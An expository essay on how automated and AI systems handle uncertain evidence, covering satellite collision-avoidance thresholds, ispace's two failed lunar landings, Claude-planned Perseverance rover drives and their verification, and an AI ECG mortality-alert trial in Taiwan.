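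They propose testing the miss distance directly. They would assume that the objects will touch, then calculate how often tracking errors would produce a predicted miss at least as large as the one observed. This frequency is a significance probability, or P-value. For a direct hit with equal errors in every direction, it is exp(−D² / 2S²), where D is the predicted miss distance and S is the tracking error. With a predicted miss of five radii, the P-value is 0.0004% at an error of 1 radius, 36% at 3.5 and over 99% at 50. It rises as the data get worse because a collision becomes harder to rule out, so a value of 99% doesn't mean that a collision is 99% likely.

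The same expression, multiplied by R² / 2S², appears in the approximate formula for collision probability, so both measures rank two close approaches in the same order if they have the same error and combined radius. The rankings can differ only when the errors or sizes differ, which is where dilution matters.

To illustrate the drawbacks of each rule, suppose the combined radius is 5 metres, the error is 250 metres, both objects are equally well tracked, and crossing points are spread evenly over the plane.

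| Rule | Operator moves if predicted miss is below | Direct hits dismissed | Moves per real collision course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability above 1 in 10,000 | 290 m | 50% | 3,500 |
| P-value above 1% | 760 m | 1% | 23,000 |
| Collision probability above 3 in 10 million | 900 m | 0.15% | 33,000 |
| Four-standard-deviation regions overlap | 1,400 m | under 0.001% | 80,000 |

In this example, the usual threshold dismisses half of all direct hits. A much lower threshold on the same probability does about as well as the newer tests, although Balch and colleagues call the pursuit of small probabilities unproductive. They are right that no single threshold gives the same detection rate at every size of error. The overlap rule does far better than its guarantee here, but it needs about 47,000 more moves per collision course than the lower threshold to catch the last 0.15% of direct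 hits.

Real data show the same trade-off. In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to 76,225 NASA records of close approaches, taken about 12 hours beforehand. The usual collision probability was at least 1 in 10,000 in 315 cases, and the P-value was at least that high in 11,576. Raising the P-value threshold to 10% reduced its alarms to 5,246 but left out 79 of the 315 cases.

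In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman acknowledge that the collision probability can give a false sense of safety when position errors are large, a problem known as dilution. But they conclude that operators deciding whether to manoeuvre should treat diluted probabilities no differently from others. They prefer to assume that no manoeuvre is needed and ask for evidence against that assumption. The P-value test instead starts by assuming a collision, so poor data becomes a reason to manoeuvre.

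Elkantassi and Davison reply that the practical effect matters more than which assumption sounds natural. NASA's approach exposes satellites to a small unmeasured risk from poorly tracked objects, while the alternative makes operators use fuel and lose mission time avoiding objects that would nearly always have missed. At a base rate of one in a million, NASA's approach seems the better default for deciding whether to manoeuvre, but it seems a poor reason to stop tracking.

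### Thresholds in 2025 and 2026

NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) explains that the agency chose collision probability to judge whether its missions comply with its requirements. NASA's 2026 best-practices handbook tells operators to plan how to reduce the risk when the probability exceeds a severity threshold. Carpenter and colleagues describe 1 in 10,000 as a common threshold for dismissing an event. The European Space Agency used the same figure in 2019, when it moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus to avoid a Starlink satellite.

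Launches have stricter limits because a rocket's path is less certain and a delay may cause little disruption. The NASA handbook gives example limits of a 1 in 1 million collision probability or a distance of 200 km for launches passing spacecraft with people on board, and 1 in 100,000 or 25 km for those passing other working satellites.

SpaceX, which operates the Starlink internet satellites, uses a much lower threshold of 3 in 10 million, along with additional criteria based on miss distance, according to its July 2026 report to the US communications regulator (SpaceX, 2026). An operator who acts at 1 in 10,000 treats a collision as about 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, while SpaceX treats it as over 3 million times as bad. The lower threshold makes more sense for a company whose other satellites would have to fly through the debris.

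Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, from Space.com, puts the total for the year at over 355,000. SpaceX describes these manoeuvres as automated. In its securities filing, as quoted by Privett in *Musk’s SpaceX applies to launch 1m satellites into orbit*, the company claims over 1,000 a day in 2025, although its reports to the regulator imply about 800.

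Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) reports 50,666 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to November 2024 and 144,404 in the next six. The count also depends on the number of satellites and the threshold for manoeuvring, so the increase doesn't mean that the danger nearly tripled.

Automation can apply a threshold quickly, but it can't correct bad inputs. SpaceX complains that some operators share physically implausible predicted paths, such as paths that fall back to Earth for satellites in stable circular orbits. Others report covariances that are too small, which is the opposite of dilution and can be more dangerous. If the real error is 3.5 radii, a predicted miss of 5 radii means a 1.5% chance of collision. If the operator instead reports an error of 1 radius, the calculated chance falls to 0.001%, and the automated system may do nothing.

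Two automated satellites could also move into each other's path while trying to avoid a collision. When another company's satellites pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees with that company that it will be responsible for moving its satellites well in advance, and SpaceX will be responsible closer to the encounter. If the other company doesn't move its satellite far enough, or at all, SpaceX can still move its own. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in the six months.

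Machine learning has a smaller role than this automation might suggest. Elkantassi and colleagues say that researchers widely use it to predict collision risk, but that it can require a lot of computing. They also describe a decision-support system that combines it with a theory of belief similar to the one Balch and colleagues favour. The system's results in simulations were encouraging, but its routine use was still under evaluation. Models also have almost no real collisions to learn from. A model trained to predict the probability that the standard calculation will give closer to the encounter may save time, but it will inherit that calculation's faults.

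### When nobody finds out if the warning was right

If an operator moves a satellite and nothing hits it, the operator can't tell from that whether the warning was right. Later tracking can improve the estimate of where the satellite would have gone, but usually not to within a few metres. If the operator doesn't move the satellite after a warning of a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, a miss is little evidence that the estimate was accurate, because a miss would be very likely whether the true risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

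Combining many warnings gives only a weak test of whether their probabilities are right. The probabilities in Elkantassi and colleagues' 76,225 records add up to about 1.4 collisions, and the data contain none. Even if every probability were right and nobody had manoeuvred, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing no collisions. Some operators may also have moved their satellites in the last 12 hours before closest approach, which weakens the test further.

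A large number of manoeuvres does not prove that they prevented any collisions. If all 355,000 Starlink manoeuvres in a year had been made in response to a collision probability exactly at SpaceX's threshold, they would have prevented about 0.1 collisions, or one every ten years. Many of the probabilities were presumably higher, so the true figure could be much larger. A year without a Starlink collision is consistent with both the low figure and a much larger one.

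A rule can also protect an operator from blame while doing little to protect the satellite. In *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, Hejduk and Snow discuss moving a satellite whenever the predicted miss distance is smaller than the size of the objects, even if the collision probability is low. They say this does little to reduce the statistical risk but may greatly reduce "political risk", because people would ask why nobody had moved the satellite when a collision was predicted. Such cases are rare, as only about 0.005% of events in NASA's database had a predicted miss distance below 20 metres.

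Operators therefore test the parts of the calculation whose results they can observe, most usefully the position error. Every new set of tracking data shows how far off an earlier prediction was, so analysts can check thousands of times whether the errors are as large as the covariance implied. This check needs no collisions, and it would expose the overconfident covariances that SpaceX complains about. It is weakest for very large, rare errors and for debris that radars seldom detect.

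Carpenter and colleagues created test collisions from 19,317 real encounters. They shifted the positions to make one hit and one miss from each encounter, then added realistic tracking errors. Both measures separated hits from misses well when the two were far apart. When they were close together, the P-value caught more of the hits for the same number of false alarms. But half of the test cases were collisions, compared with perhaps one in a million in orbit, so the test gives little indication of how many needless manoeuvres operators would make. The researchers call for a study of false alarms on a very large set of historical records before anyone adopts the new measure.

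The NASA handbook recommends validating collision-assessment software 6 to 12 months before flight. The US Office of Space Commerce's *Conjunction Screening Testset Users Guide* (2026) offers a set of predicted orbits and a list of close approaches that developers can use to test their screening software. The list comes from another program, whose makers expect it to find nearly all the close approaches but cannot guarantee that it finds every one. The guide therefore tells developers to use the set to diagnose problems, not to prove that their software is fit for operations.

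## The Moon lander that rejected its altimeter

Satellite operators use estimates of tracking error to judge how likely a collision is. A spacecraft landing on its own can use the same kind of estimate to check its instruments' readings. In April 2023, software on the first lander from the Japanese company ispace rejected correct readings from its altimeter. The lander ran out of fuel about 5 km above the Moon and fell.

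The software was conventional automation, not AI, and engineers had written the rejection rule to protect the lander from a broken sensor. When a reading is far from a system's estimate, either the sensor or the estimate is wrong, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

### The descent into Atlas crater

The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April, according to the analysis that ispace (2023) published a month later. A laser rangefinder measured its height above the ground, while an inertial measurement unit tracked its movement. SpaceNews reports that the heights from the two instruments agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas, a crater more than 50 miles wide.

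The ground drops about 3 km inside the rim, so the measured height suddenly rose by that much. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the rangefinder. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the rule was there "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure".

At about 1:43, the scheduled landing time, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 m/s, which would have been correct just above the surface. Its estimated height was zero, but it was actually about 5 km up. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground. After the fuel ran out, a fall from 5 km in lunar gravity would have taken about 80 seconds and ended at roughly 125 m/s, which fits the reported impact speed of more than 100 m/s.

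The cliff explains only about 3 km of the 5 km error. Drift in the estimate and lower ground farther along the route may each explain some of the rest, but ispace's statement gives no breakdown.

ispace had originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, to get more out of the flight for itself and its customers. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that the company chose the final target only a month before the December 2022 launch. Its landing simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. The American company Draper had developed the software, but Ujiie accepted the blame for ispace, which had set the requirements.

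### How a navigation filter rejects a reading

A navigation filter continuously estimates a craft's position and speed, and the likely error in that estimate. It uses measured accelerations to predict the next sensor reading, then compares the prediction with the actual reading and corrects the estimate. The usual kind is the extended Kalman filter, which NASA has used since Apollo.

Before making the correction, the filter can test whether the reading is believable. Carpenter and D’Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, describe a test that divides the squared difference by its expected variance (the square of its standard deviation). For a single height reading:

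test value = (measured height − predicted height)² / (variance of prediction + variance of altimeter)

If the errors follow a bell curve of the expected width, the test value averages 1 and exceeds 9 for about 0.3% of good readings. A designer might therefore reject any reading with a value above 9. When several measurements arrive together, a matrix version of the formula gives the test value, and the limit depends on the number of measurements.

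Suppose the predicted height has a standard deviation of 80 metres and the altimeter reading has one of 60 metres. These figures are invented, and ispace's own rule may have been simpler. The expected variance of the difference between the two is 6,400 + 3,600 = 10,000 square metres.

| Cause of the difference | Difference | Test value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 150 m | 2.25 | Accept |
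| Altimeter fault | 3,000 m | 900 | Reject |
| Cliff missing from the software's terrain | 3,000 m | 900 | Reject |

The last two rows are identical because the test uses only the difference and its expected size. Even a very large test value would not show whether the altimeter or the terrain model was wrong.

Accepting every reading would also be dangerous. In this example, the filter gives an accepted reading a weight of 6,400 / 10,000, or 64%. If a lander were 2,000 metres up and a broken altimeter added 3,000 metres, one reading would raise the estimated height by 1,920 metres, and the lander would brake far too late. Carpenter and D'Souza call rejection essential for an extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved relationships with straight lines, because large corrections make that approximation fail.

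Once a filter rejects its altimeter, it has to estimate height from the inertial sensors alone. An error of 1 m/s in vertical speed then adds 60 metres to the height error every minute. Inertial sensors also can't detect the ground, so even if they had tracked the lander's path perfectly, its estimated height above the crater floor could still have been wrong by 3 km.

A well-designed filter increases its expected error while it goes without readings, so it may eventually accept the altimeter again. In the example, the expected error would have to reach 1,000 metres before a 3,000-metre difference passed the test. If the error started at 80 metres and grew by 1 metre a second, that would take about 15 minutes, far longer than a lander normally takes to descend the last few kilometres. The software on ispace's lander seems to have rejected the rangefinder's readings permanently.

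### When to doubt the sensor

A surprising reading should count against the sensor if, in those conditions, sensor faults are more common than gaps in the model. Suppose an altimeter develops a fault that produces such a reading in 1 of every 1,000 descents. Over a well-mapped plain, the chance of an unexpected 3 km drop might be 1 in 100,000, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the altimeter is broken. On a route that crosses the rim of Atlas, a working altimeter is almost certain to report the drop, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the reading is right.

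The rejection rule was therefore reasonable for Lacus Somniorum. After the change of site, a large jump was more likely to be real than a fault, but the software still treated it as a fault. The timing and size of the jump also suggested that the altimeter was right, since a fault would have had to occur by chance just as the lander crossed the rim and add about the height of the cliff to the reading. The software couldn't use that evidence because its terrain model didn't include the cliff.

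A filter's estimate of its own error can also be too low. If the combined error in the example were really 100 metres but the filter's estimate were 30, an ordinary difference of 150 metres would have a test value of 25, and the filter would reject a good reading. Satellite operators sometimes share covariances that are too small in the same way, but here the mistake makes the system ignore the evidence that could correct it.

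### The second lander

ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025, also after a problem with measuring height. This time the rangefinder supplied its measurements too late. ispace's *Mission 2 “SMBC x HAKUTO-R VENTURE MOON” 技術要因分析の報告会* (2025), a set of slides on the technical causes, shows that valid readings should have begun by a height of 3 km but began at 893 metres. The lander then braked hard. At about 650 metres it was still falling at 66 m/s, when the plan called for 44. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at the same deceleration it needed 2.25 times as much room. The last data put it at 192 metres and 42 m/s.

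The repairs made after the first crash worked, even though the second crash looks similar. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company insists on this point, and the flight data support it. The terrain on the approach caused no trouble, the error in estimated height during the final descent was within expectations, and the lander hit the ground only about 370 metres from its target. A better rule for judging readings could not have helped while the lander was getting no valid ones.

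ispace had reason to think the rangefinder would work from 3 km. In tests on the ground it had measured distances of up to 7.5 km to surfaces about as reflective as the landing site. The manufacturer thought that high speed might cut the range by 30% at worst. ispace doubled that to 60%, which left exactly the 3 km it needed.

That calculation allowed for high speed but not for dark ground. In the company's tests over less reflective surfaces, the rangefinder had reached only 4.5 km at one site and 3 km at another. Cutting those ranges by the same 60% would have left 1.8 km and 1.2 km, much closer to what happened. The speed allowance was also partly a guess, because ispace had tested the rangefinder in motion at 55 m/s, over distances of no more than about 1.5 km, whereas the lander would be travelling at 70 to 200 m/s at altitudes of 10 to 3 km. The company considered testing from an aircraft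 but couldn't devise a practical plan.

ispace has not established why the range fell short. It could not rule out unexpectedly dark soil, poor performance at speed or radiation damage, nor the effects of a weaker laser and a shallower beam angle than on the first lander.

The missing readings were also evidence, though ambiguous. At an estimated height of 2 km, a missing reading could mean that the lander was higher than estimated or that the rangefinder was not working properly. A cautious rule would brake early whenever a reading was overdue, using some extra fuel. This would be one way to follow a recommendation from the outside task force that ispace set up after the crash, which was to use leftover fuel to reduce the risk of landing. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists six other recommendations, including more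 testing and better fault detection and recovery. D'Souza, the co-editor of the NASA handbook, was a member of the task force.

### Remedies and what they cost

Testing against the real terrain would probably have been the easiest way to save the first lander, because a simulated descent over the rim of Atlas should have exposed the problem before launch. The drawback is mainly lost time and flexibility, since a company that tests this way must either repeat the tests whenever it changes the landing site or stop changing the site. Such tests would not have helped Resilience much unless they also reproduced how its laser behaved at speed over dark ground.

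A second kind of sensor might have helped both landers. The task force recommended terrain-relative navigation, which estimates a craft's position by comparing camera images with a stored map, and ispace plans to adopt it. A camera could have supplied position estimates while Resilience had no range measurements. It could also have shown that the first lander was inside Atlas crater, though the software would still have needed the crater's true depth to calculate the lander's height.

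Camera images take time to process. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that if a filter handles this delay badly, its rejection test can discard an accurate measurement. ispace also plans to use lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Dark ground could weaken the signals of a lidar and a laser rangefinder at the same time, so the camera is the addition more independent of the rangefinder.

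Voting among sensors would have affected the two crashes very differently. Three working altimeters would all have reported the drop into Atlas, and software that let them outvote its own prediction would have accepted their readings. Resilience carried two laser rangefinders that gave the same result, which ispace took as evidence against damage from contamination or launch vibration. But like the Nevada seismometers on a shared data link, they offered little protection against a cause that affected both. Extra altimeters also add weight and expense, and with only two, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong.

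Software can also readmit a rejected sensor if its later readings make sense. A working altimeter above a crater floor would show the height falling at the rate the inertial sensors implied, while a broken one might stick at one value, jump about or stop sending readings. But some faults add a constant error, and the height would still appear to fall at the right rate. If one fault in ten is of this kind, consistent readings cut the odds of a fault over the plain from 100:1 to 10:1. The altimeter would still probably be broken, so it isn't safe to readmit it on consistency alone.

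The first lander also had evidence against its altitude estimate that didn't depend on the rangefinder. A craft at zero height that is still descending should touch the ground almost at once, so each further second without a landing was a sign that the estimate was wrong. A rule to start using the rangefinder again at that point might have saved the lander, if enough fuel remained to descend another 5 km.

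Forcing the filter to use one altimeter reading is not enough to make it accept later ones. In the worked example, one forced reading would move the estimate 1,920 metres towards the altimeter's, leaving a gap of 1,080 metres. The filter would also become more confident, as it does after any update, so the next reading would have a test value of nearly 200 and fail. When a filter has become overconfident but its position estimate still seems sound, Carpenter and D'Souza suggest keeping the estimate and resetting the expected error. If the expected error were reset to 3,000 metres, the filter would accept the altimeter's reading and its estimate would move almost all the way to it.

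NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) recommends that operators be able to override the rejection test. The setting it describes lets them apply the test, exclude the sensor or accept its readings regardless. NASA says that nobody has ever attributed a failure to an extended Kalman filter on its missions, including well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights. That record is a good argument for keeping rejection tests, but NASA still recommends the override. During a lunar landing, people on Earth would have only minutes to notice a mistaken rejection and send a command.

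In June 2025, ispace (2025) estimated that choosing new landing sensors and expanding its tests would add as much as 1.5 billion yen, or about $10 million, to the combined cost of its next two missions. The changes have not yet been tried on the Moon. sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026) reports that the next lander, ULTRA, has passed its preliminary design review and is due to launch in 2028.

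### The lander and the pilot

The Superjet captain who switched off his terrain warnings made a similar mistake, because he too rejected evidence that conflicted with his picture of the ground. But he could have climbed safely without knowing whether the warning was true. It implied that the ground was closer than he thought, and climbing would have done little harm if it was false. The lander had no equally safe option. Its altimeter showed the ground farther away than expected. Trusting a false reading could have made it hit the surface at speed, but rejecting a true one left it hovering until its fuel ran out.

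The captain could also have thought of other explanations, such as having lost track of his turn. The lander's software was programmed with only one explanation for a large disagreement, but its engineers could have added another. The captain had 24 seconds after a startling alarm to begin a climb, whereas the engineers had at least a month between choosing Atlas and the launch, and more than four months after that before the landing.

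## Hazards on Mars mapped by a language model

The simulations for ispace's first landing failed to show the danger at Atlas crater because they did not adequately include its terrain. Engineers who plan drives for Mars rovers have a similar problem. They can test a route only on a model of the ground, and nobody can go to Mars to check it. In December 2025 they let Claude, Anthropic's AI model, look for the hazards and plan routes from orbital data. NASA's Perseverance rover followed these routes for 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

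Both drives ended safely. Engineers and software checked Claude's work in several ways, and each check could catch some kinds of mistake. But none could reliably detect soft sand under a firm-looking surface before the rover drove onto it.

### From orbital images to waypoints

A radio signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover in real time. Human drivers instead choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send them to the rover as a plan. Claude chose the waypoints for the two drives, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages the rover for NASA. The model analysed images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter, and slope data from maps of ground height. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples,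 then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised the result and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from an earlier Mars mission. The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time it takes to plan a route.

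By criticizing its own route, Claude could catch a segment that crossed a boulder field it had already identified, but not a hazard missing from the orbital images. Language models also tend to repeat their errors when asked again, so Claude might misread the same patch of ground in every revision.

### What engineers checked before the drives

JPL's drivers reviewed the routes and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic. Where the route ran through a narrow gap between sand ripples, they divided it more finely than Claude had, because ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the ripples more clearly. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that the drivers also planned the first short stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, from images of the surface ahead. On the rest of the drive, the rover's self-driving software could choose paths only inside marked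 "keep-in zones".

The ground-level images were good independent evidence about rocks and ripples, because they came from a different camera at a different angle and much closer range. They were less useful for distant ground, where detail is poor and rises hide whatever is behind them. Like the orbital images, they showed only the surface.

Reviewing a finished route differs from planning one independently. If some drivers had planned the same drives without seeing Claude's routes, comparing the two sets of plans might have revealed hazards that only one plan avoided.

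The engineers also ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked over 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of values a rover reports about itself. JPL says this was to ensure that the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

Such a simulation can expose a faulty command, or a turn that would tilt the rover too far on a known slope. But the large number of variables is little evidence that the simulated ground matches the real ground. If the model treats a sand-filled hollow as firm, all 500,000 values can look normal. The 28 or 29 checks behind Petrov's missile alarm had the same weakness, because they all used light from one telescope.

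### How the rover checks the ground ahead

The rover's own navigation software, ENav, was the only check that could use new images during the drive. It is conventional automation and can look for obstacles up to about 15 metres ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*.

*Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation* (McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the rover maps terrain. Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions. A nearby rock shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so the software can calculate how far away each point is. It combines these measurements into a height map, which it updates as the rover moves.

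*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and del Sesto, 2020) describes how ENav then ranks possible paths and checks whether the best ones are safe. For each position along a path, an algorithm called ACE draws a box around the area where each wheel might be. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box and works out bounds on the rover's tilt, its suspension angles and the gap beneath its body. ENav rejects paths that could break a safety limit. If it can't find a safe one, the drive stops and people on Earth decide what to do.

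Suppose the rover's underside is 60 cm above the bottom of its wheels (an invented figure), and a path goes over a rock 50 cm high. If the lowest ground in the wheel boxes is level with the base of the rock, the underside clears the rock by at least 10 cm. If the boxes also contain a hollow 15 cm deep, the underside could drop to 45 cm above the rock's base, so ENav rejects the path.

The boxes grow with distance and on slopes where the rover may slip, because its future position is less certain there. Larger boxes include more high and low points, so greater uncertainty makes ACE more cautious. For satellite operators, by contrast, the calculated probability of a collision can fall when tracking data get worse.

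This was a strong check for rocks that Claude might have missed. In 2023 the same onboard system steered Perseverance through a boulder field called Snowdrift Peak, past rocks that the orbital images did not show. But a height map records the shape of the ground, not its strength, so a flat patch of loose sand can pass every ACE test.

### Soft ground that looks firm

In spring 2009 the rover Spirit broke through a crust on the Martian surface, sank into soft sand and never got out. NASA notes that a darker layer had covered the soft soil, so the site did not stand out in an earlier image. A simulation based on such images would probably have shown the rover driving over firm ground.

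Images that Spirit took before it got stuck may have contained one clue to the danger. The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* reports that the sand seemed to fill a small crater, which engineers could detect only as a subtle dip in a height model they made from those images. A more careful analysis might have revealed the dip in advance, but avoiding every shallow dip on Mars would mean many needless detours.

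After Spirit got stuck, engineers on Earth drove a test rover into a prepared bed of soft soil, where it sank as intended (JPL, *Test Rover Sinks into Prepared Soil*, 2009). The simulation helped them plan an escape because by then they knew what kind of ground to simulate.

Perseverance has also driven onto ground that was softer than it looked. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such slope, Summerland Trail, on the way out of Jezero Crater. Planners expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and looked like ground that Perseverance and another rover had already crossed. The wheels got very little traction, and many drives stopped early. Drivers eventually found a better way up near some exposed rocks.

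The rover detects this problem by measuring slip:

slip = distance between the position implied by wheel turns and the position seen by the cameras / distance the wheels turned

At a sandy place called Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%. At 94% slip, a rover driving straight ahead moves only about 6 cm for each metre its wheels turn. The team gave up and went elsewhere.

A slip limit can stop a drive before the rover digs itself in, so a missed patch of sand need not end the mission. But the limit triggers only once the wheels are on bad ground, and it works only if the cameras can track features on the surface. One 75-metre stretch with few such features caused 42% of the mission's tracking failures up to December 2025. To cross it, drivers switched off the usual response to these failures and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rover's design should let it free itself even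 after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground there had proved firm.

Trained models may be able to predict slip from images. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to score how easily a rover could cross the ground in each part of a camera image. They assume that ground that looks like loose sand will probably behave like loose sand. This is a reasonable general rule, but Spirit and Summerland Trail show how it can fail.

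In *Learning to Drive on Mars*, Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on images and slip measurements from 45 km of Perseverance's driving. The model gives ground a high penalty if it predicts a lot of slip or if its prediction is very uncertain. In tests on drives not used in training, it flagged about 70% of the image points that the researchers counted as unsafe, and about 84% of the points it flagged were unsafe.

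"Unsafe" here meant protruding rocks and the worst tenth of slip measurements, so the model's detection rate for ground that could trap a rover is unknown. Perseverance has rarely slipped badly, and collecting more examples on Mars would mean driving it over dangerous ground.

### The price of a false hazard

The rover takes a longer route if Claude marks safe ground as hazardous, but the mission may end if Claude marks hazardous ground as safe and the other checks also fail. NASA wants Perseverance to keep working for more than another decade, or at least 3,500 Martian days. Suppose that a detour takes a tenth of a day and getting stuck would lose all 3,500. The action threshold is then 0.1 / 3,500, so a detour is worthwhile if the chance of getting stuck is above 1 in 35,000.

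Longer detours need stronger evidence of a hazard to justify them. JPL's drivers took Perseverance into Snowdrift Peak because going around would have taken weeks. If the detour had taken 20 days, the threshold on the same figures would be about 0.6%. Even on the route through, the rover drove 759 metres to cover a straight-line distance of 520 metres, according to Digital Trends.

Too much caution can also leave a rover with no acceptable route. Older rovers' software treated the vehicle as a disc, so it rejected routes over rocks that could have passed safely between the wheels. In simulations reported in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), this approach succeeded on 40% of maps with rocks covering 10% of the ground. Its path inefficiency on those maps was 33%, compared with nearly zero for ACE, the paper's method.

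ENav has been too cautious as well. JPL first limited it to slopes of up to 16 degrees, based on how a test rover performed in pure sand. For about two months in 2024, steeper slopes and more closely spaced rocks prevented Perseverance from driving itself at all. Engineers relaxed some of the limits after further simulations.

### What a safe arrival shows

The two drives were too short to show much about how often Claude misses hazards. The table gives the chance of driving their combined 456 metres without meeting a serious missed hazard, assuming that such hazards are scattered at random along Claude's routes and that any one of them would stop the rover.

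| True rate of serious missed hazards | Chance of two safe drives |
|---|---|
| One every 500 metres | 40% |
| One every kilometre | 63% |
| One every 10 km | 96% |
| One every 100 km | 99.5% |

Two safe drives therefore favour a rate of one hazard every 10 km over one every kilometre by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. If the rate were one every 10 km, a rover would have to drive 30 km to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one hazard. That is about two-thirds of the distance Perseverance had driven by October 2026, when NASA (2026) announced that the rover had set the off-world distance record.

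Safe arrival is even weaker evidence about Claude itself, because the drivers or ENav might have corrected its mistakes. The rover's path is better evidence. On 10 December the actual path closely matched the planned one, according to NASA's description of the route map. If Claude had planned a route through large rocks, ENav would probably have steered around them and the two paths would have differed. The match suggests that there were few such rocks on the route, but it is weak evidence of how firm the nearby sand was.

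The rover's safe arrival also doesn't show whether the ground that Claude avoided was dangerous. The rover would have arrived safely whether a sand ripple beside the route was soft or firm, so its arrival is almost no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1). Satellite operators have the same difficulty after moving a satellite to avoid a possible collision. Close-up images could confirm that a boulder field was real, but measuring how much the rover slips on a ripple would require driving on it.

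JPL and Anthropic do not appear to have published a figure for how accurately Claude identified hazards. Engineers could estimate this by having Claude plan routes over ground that Perseverance has already crossed, without giving it any data from those drives, and comparing its hazard map with the measured slip. This would reveal some hazards that Claude missed, and some that it wrongly marked on ground that drivers had thought safe enough to cross.

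In Chiu and colleagues' training data, ground that drivers have always avoided counts as a bad example, even though no rover has driven on it to show whether it is dangerous. A model trained this way can learn from the drivers' good judgment, but it can also learn to avoid safe ground.

### Rover planning in 2026

JPL does not seem to have announced another AI-planned drive in 2026, but it has improved the rover's ability to locate itself on an orbital map. Even an accurate hazard map is little help if the rover's estimated position is wrong. On 2 February, Perseverance found its position by comparing its own images with a stored map. Part of the computer's memory is faulty, so the software repeats the calculation and accepts a result only if two runs agree to within about 10 cm. This is a good check against memory errors, which are unlikely to produce the same wrong position twice, but it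 would not detect an error in the map.

Some researchers would give language models a more limited job. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated Moon mission in which conventional software plans the route, and a language model explains it and reruns the planner on request. About 91% of the model's answers were faithful to the planner's outputs. The explanations make the plan easier for scientists to question, but if the planner's map shows firm ground where there is soft sand, a faithful explanation will repeat the mistake.

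## Heart-trace alarms that give no reasons

Nobody can send a second rover over the ground that Claude avoided to find out whether it was dangerous, but a hospital can run a similar test on an alarm by sending it for some patients and withholding it for others. Researchers in Taiwan have run such an experiment with an alarm that marks patients as likely to die and gives no reason. A doctor can examine a patient as soon as the alarm arrives, but cannot inspect a death that may happen two months later. Doctors therefore have to decide whether the alarm's record alone is enough to act on.

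The track record of a widely used American sepsis alert turned out to be much worse than hospitals had been led to expect. Both this alert and the Taiwanese alarm learned from patient data, and neither is a language model. The Taiwanese alarm uses deep learning, while the first version of the sepsis alert was a simpler statistical formula.

### The trial in Taiwan

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity as a wavy line. Doctors order one for many reasons, including routine checks before surgery. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a model that scores each trace for the patient's risk of dying. The researchers enrolled 15,965 patients under the care of 39 doctors in emergency and internal medicine, and randomly assigned 8,001 to the alerts and 7,964 to ordinary care.

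The system sent an alert if a trace scored higher than 95% of those in an earlier reference population. Hospital patients are sicker than that population, so about 10% of them triggered an alert. The text message, which Syfrah (2021) reproduces from the trial's registry entry, named the patient, gave the risk as high and added, "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions." It included a link to the trace and the model's prediction. In *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023), the lead researcher, Chin Lin, said that nobody knew what doctors should do after such an alert. The researchers therefore asked them to take it seriously and choose the treatment themselves.

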